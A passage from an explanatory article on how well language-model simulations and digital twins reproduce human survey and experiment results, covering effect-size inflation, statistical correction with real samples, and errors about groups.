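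The inflation matters to an agency that wants to know whether any leaflet is worth the cost of printing, but not to one that only wants to pick the best of four, because the best leaflet still ranks first. Someone who wants to know which of several false posts about vaccines will do the most damage can also ignore the inflation. Bickley points out that a model may help to pick the most effective posts even if it refuses to write them.

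A researcher who uses a model's prediction to decide how many people to recruit needs the predicted effect size to be accurate. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 400 people per group, but an effect of 0.4 takes only about 100. If the model predicts 0.4 when the real effect is 0.2, a researcher who trusts it will recruit 100 people per group and have less than a one in three chance of detecting the effect.

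### How often "no effect" would match too

Many evaluations count how many human results a simulation matches instead of using correlations. Like individual accuracy, these counts need a baseline, because many treatments in social science do very little and "no effect" is often a good guess.

Shao and colleagues counted a prediction as a match if the data were precise enough to conclude that it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 comparisons, fewer than the 72 matched by predicting zero every time. Predicting zero also matched 42 of GPT-4's 58, so those 42 are no evidence that GPT-4 could predict the treatment's effect.

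The other 16 comparisons are better evidence, because GPT-4 matched the human effect and a prediction of zero effect did not. A simulation that ignored the treatments, but whose predictions were as noisy as GPT-4's, would be expected to produce only about 1.6 such matches. So GPT-4 responded to the treatments in roughly the way people did, though the count of 58 matches is poor evidence of this.

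Counting how often the model and the human data agree on statistical significance has the same weakness. The human effect was not significant in 93 of the 156 comparisons, so always predicting "not significant" would be right 60% of the time. GPT-4's predictions matched the human result in 91 (58%) or 110 (71%) of the 156 comparisons, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of its predictions.

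*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a much larger replication by Cui, Li and Zhou, which simulated 156 published studies in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A simulation that finds effects nearly everywhere will reproduce most real ones, but its results are very weak evidence that any particular effect exists in people.

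### One experiment, three models

GPT-4's effects were about twice as large as they should have been, but researchers can't correct for this by dividing every model's effects by two. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) ran the same experiment on three models and got effects of very different sizes.

In the human experiment, 522 participants rated how accurate political news headlines seemed, from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 saw only the headlines, while the other 244 also saw a label giving an AI system's assessment of each one, such as "Unverified" or "Somewhat Accurate". Hoq and Weninger wrote a persona prompt for each participant with the person's political affiliation and, where available, traits such as age, gender and education. They added the headline and any label, set the temperature to zero, and had each model answer with a single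 number.

The labels raised the human ratings slightly, and they also raised the ratings of all three models. The table shows the size of the effect as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the labels account for after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. It also shows how much more accurate people found headlines that favoured their own political side than those that favoured the other.

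| | Effect of the labels | Own side minus other side (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.168 | about 0 |

GPT-5.2, from OpenAI, came close to the human results on both measures. Gemma, from Google, got the directions right but made both effects too small. Llama, from Meta, gave answers that depended on the labels more than fifty times as strongly as people's did, by this measure, and not at all on whose side a headline favoured.

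The figure for Llama may overstate the difference somewhat. Partial eta squared depends on how much the ratings vary for other reasons, and answers at zero temperature from short personas may vary less than people's answers. If so, a shift of the same number of points would account for a larger share of the variation. Llama and Gemma are small models that Hoq and Weninger ran on their own computers, so it isn't surprising that GPT-5.2 did better. But a company that chose Llama because it was cheap, and checked only that the labels moved ratings in the right direction, would not have noticed that the size of the effect was wrong.

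A newer model erred in the opposite direction from GPT-4. Shao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two published experiments on telling people how many others cared about climate change. One had 4,003 American participants, some of whom read that 79% of Americans thought people should try to fight global warming. The other had 3,361 participants in 11 countries who believed in climate change.

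Shao and colleagues found no sign that Sonnet overestimated the average effects, and on one measure it greatly underestimated the effect. The information changed people's beliefs about what others think and do by 0.351 standard deviations, but it changed the beliefs of Sonnet's personas by only 0.065. Halving Sonnet's estimate, because the GPT-4 study had found simulated effects to be twice too large, would have made it even less accurate.

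### From past studies to a new one

Hullman and colleagues argue that checking a simulation against some experiments with known results can't rule out systematic errors when the simulation is then trusted in a new study. They call this approach "validate-then-simulate", a term they take from the sociologists Kozlowski and Evans.

They argue that agreement in one setting is evidence about another only if the model's errors are similar in both, and researchers can seldom check this. In one example they discuss, researchers found that models reproduced the main human results in trust games, in which one player decides how much money to hand to another in the hope of getting some back. The researchers took this as support for using models to study human trust more broadly. But trusting a partner with $10 in a well-known game is different from trusting a new vaccine, and a model may have been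 trained on thousands of pages about the game.

Past accuracy is an especially poor guide when a model has memorised results. If a model did well on old studies partly because their results were in its training data, it will do worse on a new one, and its past accuracy can't be used to tell how much worse. When Shao and colleagues described one of the climate experiments to Sonnet, it identified the experiment in all 20 attempts. In a separate test, it failed to reproduce the published figure for how many people held the view in question, so it may have been able to identify the study without recalling its details. Researchers can run such checks, but they can't be sure of catching every case of memorisation.

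Past studies can also confirm a simulation only to a limited degree, because human experiments measure effects imprecisely and simulating more personas doesn't make those measurements more precise. Shao and colleagues calculate that confirming a prediction to within 0.2 standard deviations takes at least 136 people per group, and confirming it to within 0.1 takes at least 540. For 63% of the comparisons in the GPT-4 archive, the human data were too imprecise to confirm even a perfect independent prediction to within 0.1 standard deviations.

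The best reply to all this is a good record on results that did not exist when the model was trained. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides one. Models forecast effects directly from the plans that economists had registered for their studies, without using personas. The test covered 1,459 questions from 36 papers and used only results released after each model's training data ended. For the newest model and most recent period, half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the published result. They clearly beat both a prediction of zero and the average effect in other papers, whereas GPT-4's raw predictions had done little better than a prediction of zero on this kind of test.

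This is strong evidence that current models can forecast many new experiments. Further training on people's individual answers in past experiments also helps with unseen studies. However, Vivalt's average error was 0.098, nearly twice the median, because a minority of forecasts missed by much more than the rest. A policymaker choosing among a hundred programmes can tolerate a few large errors, but a researcher who wants to publish the effect of one programme can't tell from past errors whether the forecast for that programme is far off.

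A good record therefore justifies using a simulation to decide what to study, as Bickley recommends, but not treating its results as measurements. Bickley adds that companies can change or retire their models without notice, so a simulation run next year may use a different model from the one with the good record. The record can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. GPT-4's predictions, for example, were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

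### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A researcher who needs a reliable estimate can combine the simulation with a small human sample from the new study. Statisticians have several methods for doing this, including a widely used family called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 people's answers to a question about trust in vaccines, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 4.1. The researcher also surveys 200 real people, chosen at random from the same population, and simulates those same 200 people in the same way. The real answers average 3.4 and the simulated ones 4.0, so the simulation runs 0.6 too high. Subtracting this from the large simulated average gives the corrected estimate:

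corrected average = 4.1 − (4.0 − 3.4) = 3.5

The simulation's bias cancels out because it affects the 10,000 and the 200 equally, so the researcher doesn't need to know where it comes from. If the simulated answers had all been a point higher, the calculation would be 5.1 − (5.0 − 3.4), which is still 3.5. To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher can correct the average in each condition and subtract one from the other.

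The bias cancels only if the 200 people are a random sample of the population that the 10,000 personas represent, and the researcher produces both sets of simulated answers in the same way. If the 200 are students and the 10,000 are meant to represent all American adults, the correction removes the bias for students, which may be quite different from the bias for all adults.

The survey alone would have given an unbiased estimate of 3.4, but adding the simulation can make the estimate more precise. The 200 people's simulated answers averaged 4.0, slightly below the population's simulated average of 4.1, which suggests that the sample happened to include a few too many distrustful people. The correction adjusts for this by raising the estimate from 3.4 to 3.5. This makes sense only if people with low simulated answers also tend to give low real answers. If they don't, the difference between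 4.0 and 4.1 is just noise, and the correction adds that noise to the estimate.

How much a simulation helps therefore depends on the correlation across people between simulated and real answers. If the simulated sample is very large and the researcher gives it the best possible weight, it reduces the number of real people needed by the square of that correlation:

people needed = people needed without the model × (1 − correlation²)

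If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with people's actual answers, a survey of 510 people can be as precise as a survey of 1,000 without the predictions. At a correlation of 0.2, it still takes 960 people. A researcher who knows the participants' ages and party loyalties could get part of this reduction from ordinary statistical adjustment, without a language model.

Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of calibration for studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, but warn that the gains may be modest because people's behaviour varies so much. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when each of several such methods improves precision. They also provide software that helps researchers decide how to split a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

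### From averages to one person

Statistical correction needs predictions that track differences between people, and success with averages doesn't guarantee them, as Wang and colleagues' shuffled answers showed.

A treatment effect gives especially little information about individuals. If a leaflet raises readers' average trust by half a point, it may have raised trust by half a point for everyone, or by a full point for half of them and not at all for the rest. It may also have raised it by a point for three quarters of them and lowered it by a point for the rest. An average effect of zero can likewise hide strong reactions that cancel out. An experiment in which each person either reads the leaflet or doesn't can't directly show how individual reactions varied, because nobody's trust is measured under both conditions at once.

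Demographic personas also miss differences between people who share the same listed traits. Two 34-year-old Texans with the same schooling and party get the same prompt, and so the same predicted probabilities, even if one is a nurse and the other has a child who reacted badly to a vaccine. To tell them apart, a model needs to know much more about each. Even that may not be enough. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

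## Simulating one particular person

To distinguish between people who share the same few traits, a model needs more information about each of them, usually from a long interview or questionnaire. The two largest tests of these simulated individuals, called digital twins, seem to contradict each other. Interviews and questionnaires made predictions much more accurate than demographics alone in one test, but the answers to more than 500 questions barely helped in the other.

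### From a life story to a prompt

Park and colleagues got more encouraging results when they built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked for about two hours to an AI interviewer, a program that read out scripted questions, transcribed the answers and used GPT-4o to decide when to ask a follow-up. The script asks for the person's life story, then covers work, health, money, religion, politics and encounters with the police. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the program might ask which trails they remembered. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words. The researchers took the script from an existing project so they couldn't tailor it to the answers they later wanted to predict.

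Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Turning a transcript into a twin doesn't require training the model. The researchers put the transcript into a prompt with up to four survey questions, told the model to answer as that person would, and recorded which options it picked. For other twins, they replaced the transcript with the person's answers to other questions, or used both. The November 2026 version of the study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for all the twins. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that many companies already hold long records of individual customers from repeat surveys and loyalty schemes. These companies may be able to skip the interviews.

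Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers give a model many examples of questions with the correct answers and adjust its internal numbers to make those answers more likely. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download and modify. They trained it on other participants' interviews and survey answers, paired with those participants' answers to the target questions. They split the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group.

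The fine-tuned model therefore never trained on the person it was predicting, but it trained on about 840 other people's answers to the same questions. If most of them gave a surprising answer, it could learn to expect that answer. Opus had to predict answers from its general knowledge and what it was told about one person.

### What the extra information added

The table shows how often each set of predictions matched people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The last column puts these match rates on a scale where predicting the most common answer scores 0% and equaling test-retest agreement scores 100%. Predictions can score above 100%, but test-retest agreement is still a useful benchmark.

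| Basis for the predictions | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Opus, paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Opus, five demographic traits | 60.4% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, demographic traits | 62.2% | 14% |
| Opus, other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Opus, interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Opus, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
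| Fine-tuned Qwen, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Twins given only demographics did hardly better than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Twins given either an interview or a set of survey answers closed half the gap between that baseline and test-retest agreement, and twins given both closed two thirds of it. This is good evidence that the twins captured something about individuals, because no prediction that ignores individual differences could have scored above 59.3%.

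Fine-tuning helped much more when the model had detailed information about each person. It raised Qwen's score from 69.0% to 75.2% when the model had interviews and survey answers, but the fine-tuned model reached only 62.2% with demographics alone.

Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a much simpler statistical method that uses no language model, to predict each answer from a person's demographics and other survey answers. The trees were right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as Opus with interviews and surveys. They were still right 69.8% of the time when only 200 other people had answered the target question. So a researcher who has long survey records, and has already put a new question to a few hundred people, may not need a language model to predict how the rest will answer. Unlike a prompted twin, though, decision trees can't predict answers to a question that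 nobody has answered yet.

The comparison with test-retest agreement slightly favors the twins. The 79.5% figure measures agreement between answers given two weeks apart, whereas the twins used information from the first round of the study to predict answers from the same round. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against people's answers two weeks later, the accuracy of twins based on interviews and surveys fell from 72.8% to 70.7%. The lower figure is the better guide to how well the twins predict later reactions.

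### Where the 85% came from

The first version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, appeared in 2024 and became known for reporting a normalised accuracy of 85%.

The 2026 version reports raw accuracy first and leaves out 27 questions that the interview had also asked, some almost word for word. Keeping them would have raised the accuracy of Opus's interview twins from 69.4% to 72.4%. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o's interview twins were right 65.6% of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 83%.

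Given only five demographic traits, GPT-4o reached a normalised accuracy of 71%. Its raw accuracy was 56.2%, which is worse than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Those five traits were therefore enough to reach most of the well-known 85%, without any other information about the participants.

### How a transcript helps

Interviews sometimes state the answers to survey questions. Park and colleagues had Opus check the transcripts of 200 participants. By its count, the average transcript stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and stated or implied the answers to 41%. One participant had been on disability for about 17 years, which makes it easy to predict that they have no supervisor at work. Another described themselves as very liberal on almost everything, which suggests less conclusively how they feel about the death penalty.

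The transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. Even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the twins were about five points more accurate than predictions from demographics. The researchers don't fully know why.

A digital twin may not need a full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy to 68.7%, so what people said mattered more than how they said it. Interviews predicted things like work, religion and well-being better than survey answers did, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. This helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone.

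### Choices with real money

The twins did much worse on games in which participants' choices affected how much money participants received. There were five such games, and participants knew that one of them would determine their bonus. In the dictator game, for example, participants had $5 and decided how much to give to a stranger. In a public goods game, four people each decided how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally among them.

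Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. Opus had an error of 0.27 when given demographics and 0.29 when given interviews and surveys, so more information about people did not make its predictions more accurate. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average.

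Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but the model did this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone. A single guess near the median can beat the average on this measure.

The results were similar for correlations across people. Within each game, Opus's predictions from interviews and surveys had an average correlation of 0.11 with people's choices, compared with 0.04 for its predictions from demographics. People's choices in one round had a correlation of 0.44 with their choices in the other.

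Some prediction error is unavoidable because people's choices vary from one occasion to the next, but this variation can't explain a correlation as low as 0.11. In the standard statistical model, each choice combines a stable tendency with random variation. If two choices by the same people have a correlation of 0.44, someone who knew everyone's stable tendency could predict a single choice with a correlation of √0.44, or about 0.66.

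The transcripts probably didn't contain the information needed for the prediction. No one said in them how they would play, and Opus found a basis for inferring it in only about 5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues tested twins on a much wider range of questions. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and well-known biases in judgement. Each person took about two and a half hours over four sessions. On the dataset's original test questions, twins had reached 88% of people's test-retest agreement, which looked at least as good as the 85% from the interview study.

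The Columbia team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how people felt about companies using algorithms to hire staff and whether they would share an article. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted each person's new answers from their earlier ones.

| Basis for the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
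|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is the score that gives credit for near misses. The difference between the last two rows, 0.002, was not statistically significant. (The second row has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, which gave the model a reason to vary its predictions.)

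We can put these numbers on the same kind of yardstick as before. In the original Twin-2K-500 data, people's repeated answers scored about 0.817 against their earlier ones. The distance from random answers to that figure is 0.817 − 0.629 = 0.188, and the twins covered 0.748 − 0.629 = 0.119 of it:

0.119 ÷ 0.188 ≈ 63%

GPT-4.1 already reached 56% with no personal information, and 62% with demographics. All of people's other answers, including 279 about their personality, added about one percentage point. These shares are approximate, because the 0.817 comes from different tasks and people may be more or less consistent on the new ones.

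The extra answers improved the correlation more, raising it from 0.145 to 0.197. For example, when participants rated how much they felt a lack of control, using all their earlier answers instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins ranked participants from low to high much better, but their predictions were still about as far from the actual ratings as before.

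A correlation of 0.197 is still low, and means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The predictions' correlation was higher for questions about personality and about dealing with technology, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others.

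To see whether a different set-up would work better, they also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original dataset. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, at zero temperature, did best, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

### Why the two studies sound so different

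The headline findings of these studies appear to conflict. The 2024 abstract reported that digital twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. When *Science Advances* published the Columbia study in 2026, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reported that twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers presented their results. If Peng and colleagues had divided their twins' accuracy by people's test-retest agreement, they would have got 0.748 ÷ 0.817, or 92%, which is higher than Park and colleagues' 85%. But random answers would get 77% by the same calculation, because Peng and colleagues' measure gives credit for near misses. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on most survey questions, and random guesses were right 35% of the time.

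The correlations are not comparable either. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for personality traits, against 0.197 in the Columbia study by Peng and colleagues. But Park and colleagues calculated theirs across each person's five traits, which tends to give much higher figures. Twins given only demographics scored 0.73 on this measure. When they calculated the correlation across people for each trait, as Peng and colleagues did for each outcome, the interview twins scored 0.56.

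A correlation of 0.56 is still much higher than 0.197, so presentation doesn't explain the whole difference. The most likely explanation is that the Columbia questions were harder. The General Social Survey asks about long-standing opinions, and the answers are closely related. To predict whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, a survey twin could use that person's answer to the same question about teenagers aged 14 to 16. The Columbia studies often asked people to react to material they had never seen, and a person's personality test scores are less useful for predicting whether they would let an algorithm judge job applicants.

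The Columbia team also used more detailed demographic personas, which leave less for a full twin to add. Their personas contained 14 traits, including religion, income and education, while Park and colleagues used only ideology, party, race, gender and age.

The choice of model made little difference to how much extra information helped. Opus was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on the General Social Survey, but it was also more accurate with demographics alone. Adding interviews and surveys to demographics gained 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 points with Opus. A weaker model therefore can't easily explain why extra information helped so little in the Columbia study.

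Peng and colleagues fairly objected that outsiders couldn't tell how closely the interviews in the 2024 version of the interview study overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since compared all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions, which is how they found the 27 they removed. Outside researchers can apply for access to the survey answers, but the interviews remain private. Three of the study's authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

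Smaller studies suggest that success depends heavily on the task. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text they had written. Many predictions had a low average error but stayed close to what the model would have guessed for anyone. Only certain models showed clear signs of predicting individual differences, and only for certain traits. The evidence was most convincing for GPT-4.

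Models may also miss relevant information in people's earlier answers, even when the prompt includes all of them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) returned to Twin-2K-500 and used a method that learns which answers matter for a given question, and in which direction, instead of giving the model every earlier answer. With a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, this raised exact-match accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another.

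### Can twins stand in for some of the participants?

If twins contain information about individuals, researchers might be able to recruit fewer people. Wang and colleagues call this statistical substitutability. Twins have it for a particular quantity, such as the effect of a leaflet, if combining their predictions with a smaller human sample gives a valid estimate at least as precise as one from the full human sample. The combination uses the correction described in the previous section, so the estimate's precision depends on how well the twins track differences between people.

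In an experiment, the correlation between twins' predictions and people's answers can overstate how well the twins distinguish one person from another. Suppose two people who read a leaflet rate their trust in vaccines at 4 and 2, and two who didn't read it rate theirs at 3 and 1. Their twins predict 3 for both readers and 2 for both non-readers. The predicted effect of one point is exactly right, and the predictions have a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings. But that correlation comes entirely from the difference between the groups, because the twins' predictions are identical within each group.

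Wang and colleagues therefore subtract each group's average from both the answers and the predictions, then correlate what is left. The correlation also matters to someone who only wants a prediction about themselves, because it measures whether a twin adds anything to the average reaction of people in the same situation.

They applied the test to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using twins based on GPT-4.1 mini. The median correlation was 0.028, close to zero. In an experiment on framing, where people judge the same facts differently depending on the wording, the effect was similar among people (0.76 standard deviations) and their twins (0.94), but the correlation within groups was 0.003.

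The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment on whether people respond to the proportion of lives saved rather than the number. In that experiment, the twins were better at predicting which people would give higher answers than at predicting the treatment's average effect, and they got the direction of that effect wrong.

Even that correlation is too low to be of much use. If a study recruits only 90% of the people it planned for, twins can make up the rest only if the square of the correlation exceeds the missing share of 0.1, which requires a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.316. With a correlation of 0.26, twins could replace at most 6.7% of the participants, even with unlimited predictions. Wang and colleagues simulated this shortfall 500 times for each experiment at its actual size, and the twins never made up the missing 10%.

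The twins may have done poorly because a person's profile has little to do with how they respond to a puzzle about framing. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a survey in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Party membership is relevant to these ratings, and the correlations were higher, reaching 0.22 for GPT-5.4, the best of six models. But the predictions reduced the variance of the estimates by 6.9% at most. When the researchers had to work out from a small sample how much weight to give the predictions, the estimates were often less precise than they would have been without the model.

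Newer models came closer to the human averages in all three model families that Wang and colleagues compared, but they weren't always better at distinguishing individuals. The correlation rose from 0.190 to 0.222 between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, but fell slightly, from 0.195 to 0.187, between two versions of Qwen. Longer descriptions of people brought some models closer to the human averages and moved others further away.

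Twins might still reduce the number of people needed for other kinds of questions. For survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues found a correlation across people of about 0.64 for twins based on interviews and surveys. A survey that needs 1,000 people could then be run with about 590, by the formula in the previous section. The real reduction would be smaller, because their method estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which tends to be higher than the correlation between the answers people give.

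To do without those 410 participants, a researcher would first have to build the twins from interviews and survey answers from a much larger group. Park and colleagues paid each person $60 for the interview and the first round of questions. That expense makes sense only if the same twins will answer many later surveys on subjects close to what people talked about. As Park and colleagues point out, an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth the cost if the goal is to predict how people exercise.

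## Systematic errors about groups of people

Long interviews are expensive, so most simulations rely on what researchers already know about people, mainly the groups they belong to. Such a simulation can get the overall result right and still be wrong about every group. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another group of the same size support a policy. A simulation that puts support at 20% and 80% gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it is off by 20 points for each group and triples the difference between them.

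The opposite error is just as hard to spot, because a simulation that puts both groups at 50% also gets the total right. But it is off by 10 points for each group and hides their disagreement.

These errors matter even to someone who cares only about the total, because they may cancel out in one population and not in another. If the more supportive group makes up 70% of voters, real support among voters is 54%, but the simulation's estimates of 20% and 80% support in the two groups give a total of 62%.

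### Tests against real polls

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center tested simulated surveys by building digital twins from profile information and comparing the results with those of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the simulations tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

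A model can understate variation within groups and exaggerate differences between them by favoring the most likely answer. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy. If the model always gives the most likely answer for a persona's group, everyone in the first group says no and everyone in the second says yes, so a difference of 20 points becomes 100. Real simulations are rarely this crude because personas usually have more than one trait, but any model that gives the most likely answer too often will err in the same direction.

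Verasight has run a series of similar tests since 2025. The firm sells surveys of real people, so it stands to gain if clients distrust simulations. Its first test, Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared several models with a poll of 1,500 American adults. The models' average errors for the whole population ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, and the average error for demographic groups was 8 points.

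*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) gives more detail about that first test. The simulation's overall estimate of President Trump's approval was only about four points off. But it recorded about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving, and its errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points. Errors for the smallest groups reached 30 points. Sampling error in the human poll explains some of that, since a sample of 50 people typically misses the true figure by around 6 points, but it can't explain an error of 30.

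In a later test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best simulated poll they could. They drew 1,000 profiles from census data, used about 15,000 past interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology and other political traits, and had GPT-5.4 give a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions. The simulated poll came within 2.1 points on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but its average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points.

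The errors were much larger within each party, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Simulated Republicans leaned too little to the right and simulated Democrats too little to the left, so their errors partly cancelled out in the total. Simulating 5,000 profiles instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not a bias that affects every profile.

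Politics may also be the easiest subject for models to predict. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 respondents' answers to 52 questions. The average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The model did well at predicting whether people would like to visit a "Trump Land" theme park, which depends heavily on party, but was off by 30 points on whether they had received inadequate medical care. When people could choose several answers from a list, 40% of real respondents chose one option that the model never selected.

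In November 2026, Verasight tested simulated polls against the results of 14 Senate elections, which it had no part in measuring. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error in the margin between the parties of 8.3 points for simulated polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls. The simulations were clearly less accurate, but not drastically so, and 14 races are too few to say much about the size of the difference.

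### Too different or too similar

Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups, while Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans were too similar. Some of that similarity may come from how Verasight built its profiles. The firm estimated each person's party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, which can produce too many odd combinations, such as Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris. Even a language model that responded sensibly to those profiles would make the parties look too similar.

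But different simulations also err in different directions for reasons unrelated to building profiles. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on subjects from crime to education. Depending on the topic, the models made groups either too similar or too different, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

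The models' answers for each group were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This can happen because groups often differ less than one might think. If 48% of men and 52% of women agree with a statement, predicting 50% for both is off by only 2 points for each. A model that predicts 42% and 58% correctly identifies which group agrees more but is off by 6 points for each.

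No fixed correction would solve the problem, because the pattern changes from study to study. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in their attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. Ratto, by contrast, found that on some questions models erased differences in circumstances, such as access to services. Enlarging every simulated difference to make up for the shrinkage would make the exaggerated ones worse.

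### Stereotyping

A model can also stereotype people without exaggerating how much groups differ. It may predict the typical answer for someone's group even when it has better information about that person. For example, a 75-year-old's earlier answers might show that she loves trying new gadgets, but the model might still predict that she would turn down a new app, because most people her age would.

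Peng and colleagues looked for this in the Columbia study by measuring, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the full twins' answers were from three other sets of answers.

| Full twins compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The same model given only demographics | 0.132 |
| The same model given no personal information | 0.175 |
| The real people | 0.252 |

The twins' answers were closest to those of the demographic personas, although the twins had hundreds of other answers to draw on. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins relied too much on demographics. The comparison is a little unfair, because people's inconsistency adds to the twins' distance from their answers. In the original Twin-2K-500 data, when people answered the same questions again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by about 0.183. That is more than the twins differed from either kind of generic answer,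 but well below the twins' distance of 0.252 from people's answers.

Park and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a similar test. Simulations based only on demographics matched the generic answers of a model with no personal information 75% of the time, but the real person's answers only 61% of the time. When interviews and survey answers were added, the simulations matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. So a model doesn't have to stereotype someone when it has detailed and relevant information about them.

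A more direct test is to change one trait in a profile, such as the person's race, and leave everything else the same. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did this and found that the models' answers changed with every demographic trait in the profiles, including in ways that don't appear in the human data. A company that used simulated customers to check whether its product treated groups fairly might find differences that don't exist among its real customers, or miss ones that do.

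### Too little variety

Simulated answers also tend to vary less than people's. In the Columbia study, the twins' answers varied less on 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that the spread of answers from simulations based on demographics was 70% of the human spread.

Suppose real and simulated passengers both give a new train service an average rating of 3.5 out of 5. If every simulated passenger answers 3 or 4, the operator will conclude that nobody is angry. But one in ten real passengers might have answered 1, perhaps because the new timetable makes them late for work.

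Verasight's tests are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Morris and Leff found that for each additional percentage point of real respondents who chose an answer, the simulated share rose by only 0.82 points on average. They suggest that the model avoids extreme predictions. But ordinary prediction errors can also produce a slope below 1, because the slope equals the correlation between the real and simulated shares multiplied by the ratio of the simulated spread to the real spread. If both sets of shares were equally spread out and had a correlation of 0.82, the slope would be 0.82 even with no shortage of extreme predictions.

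### Everyone on one line

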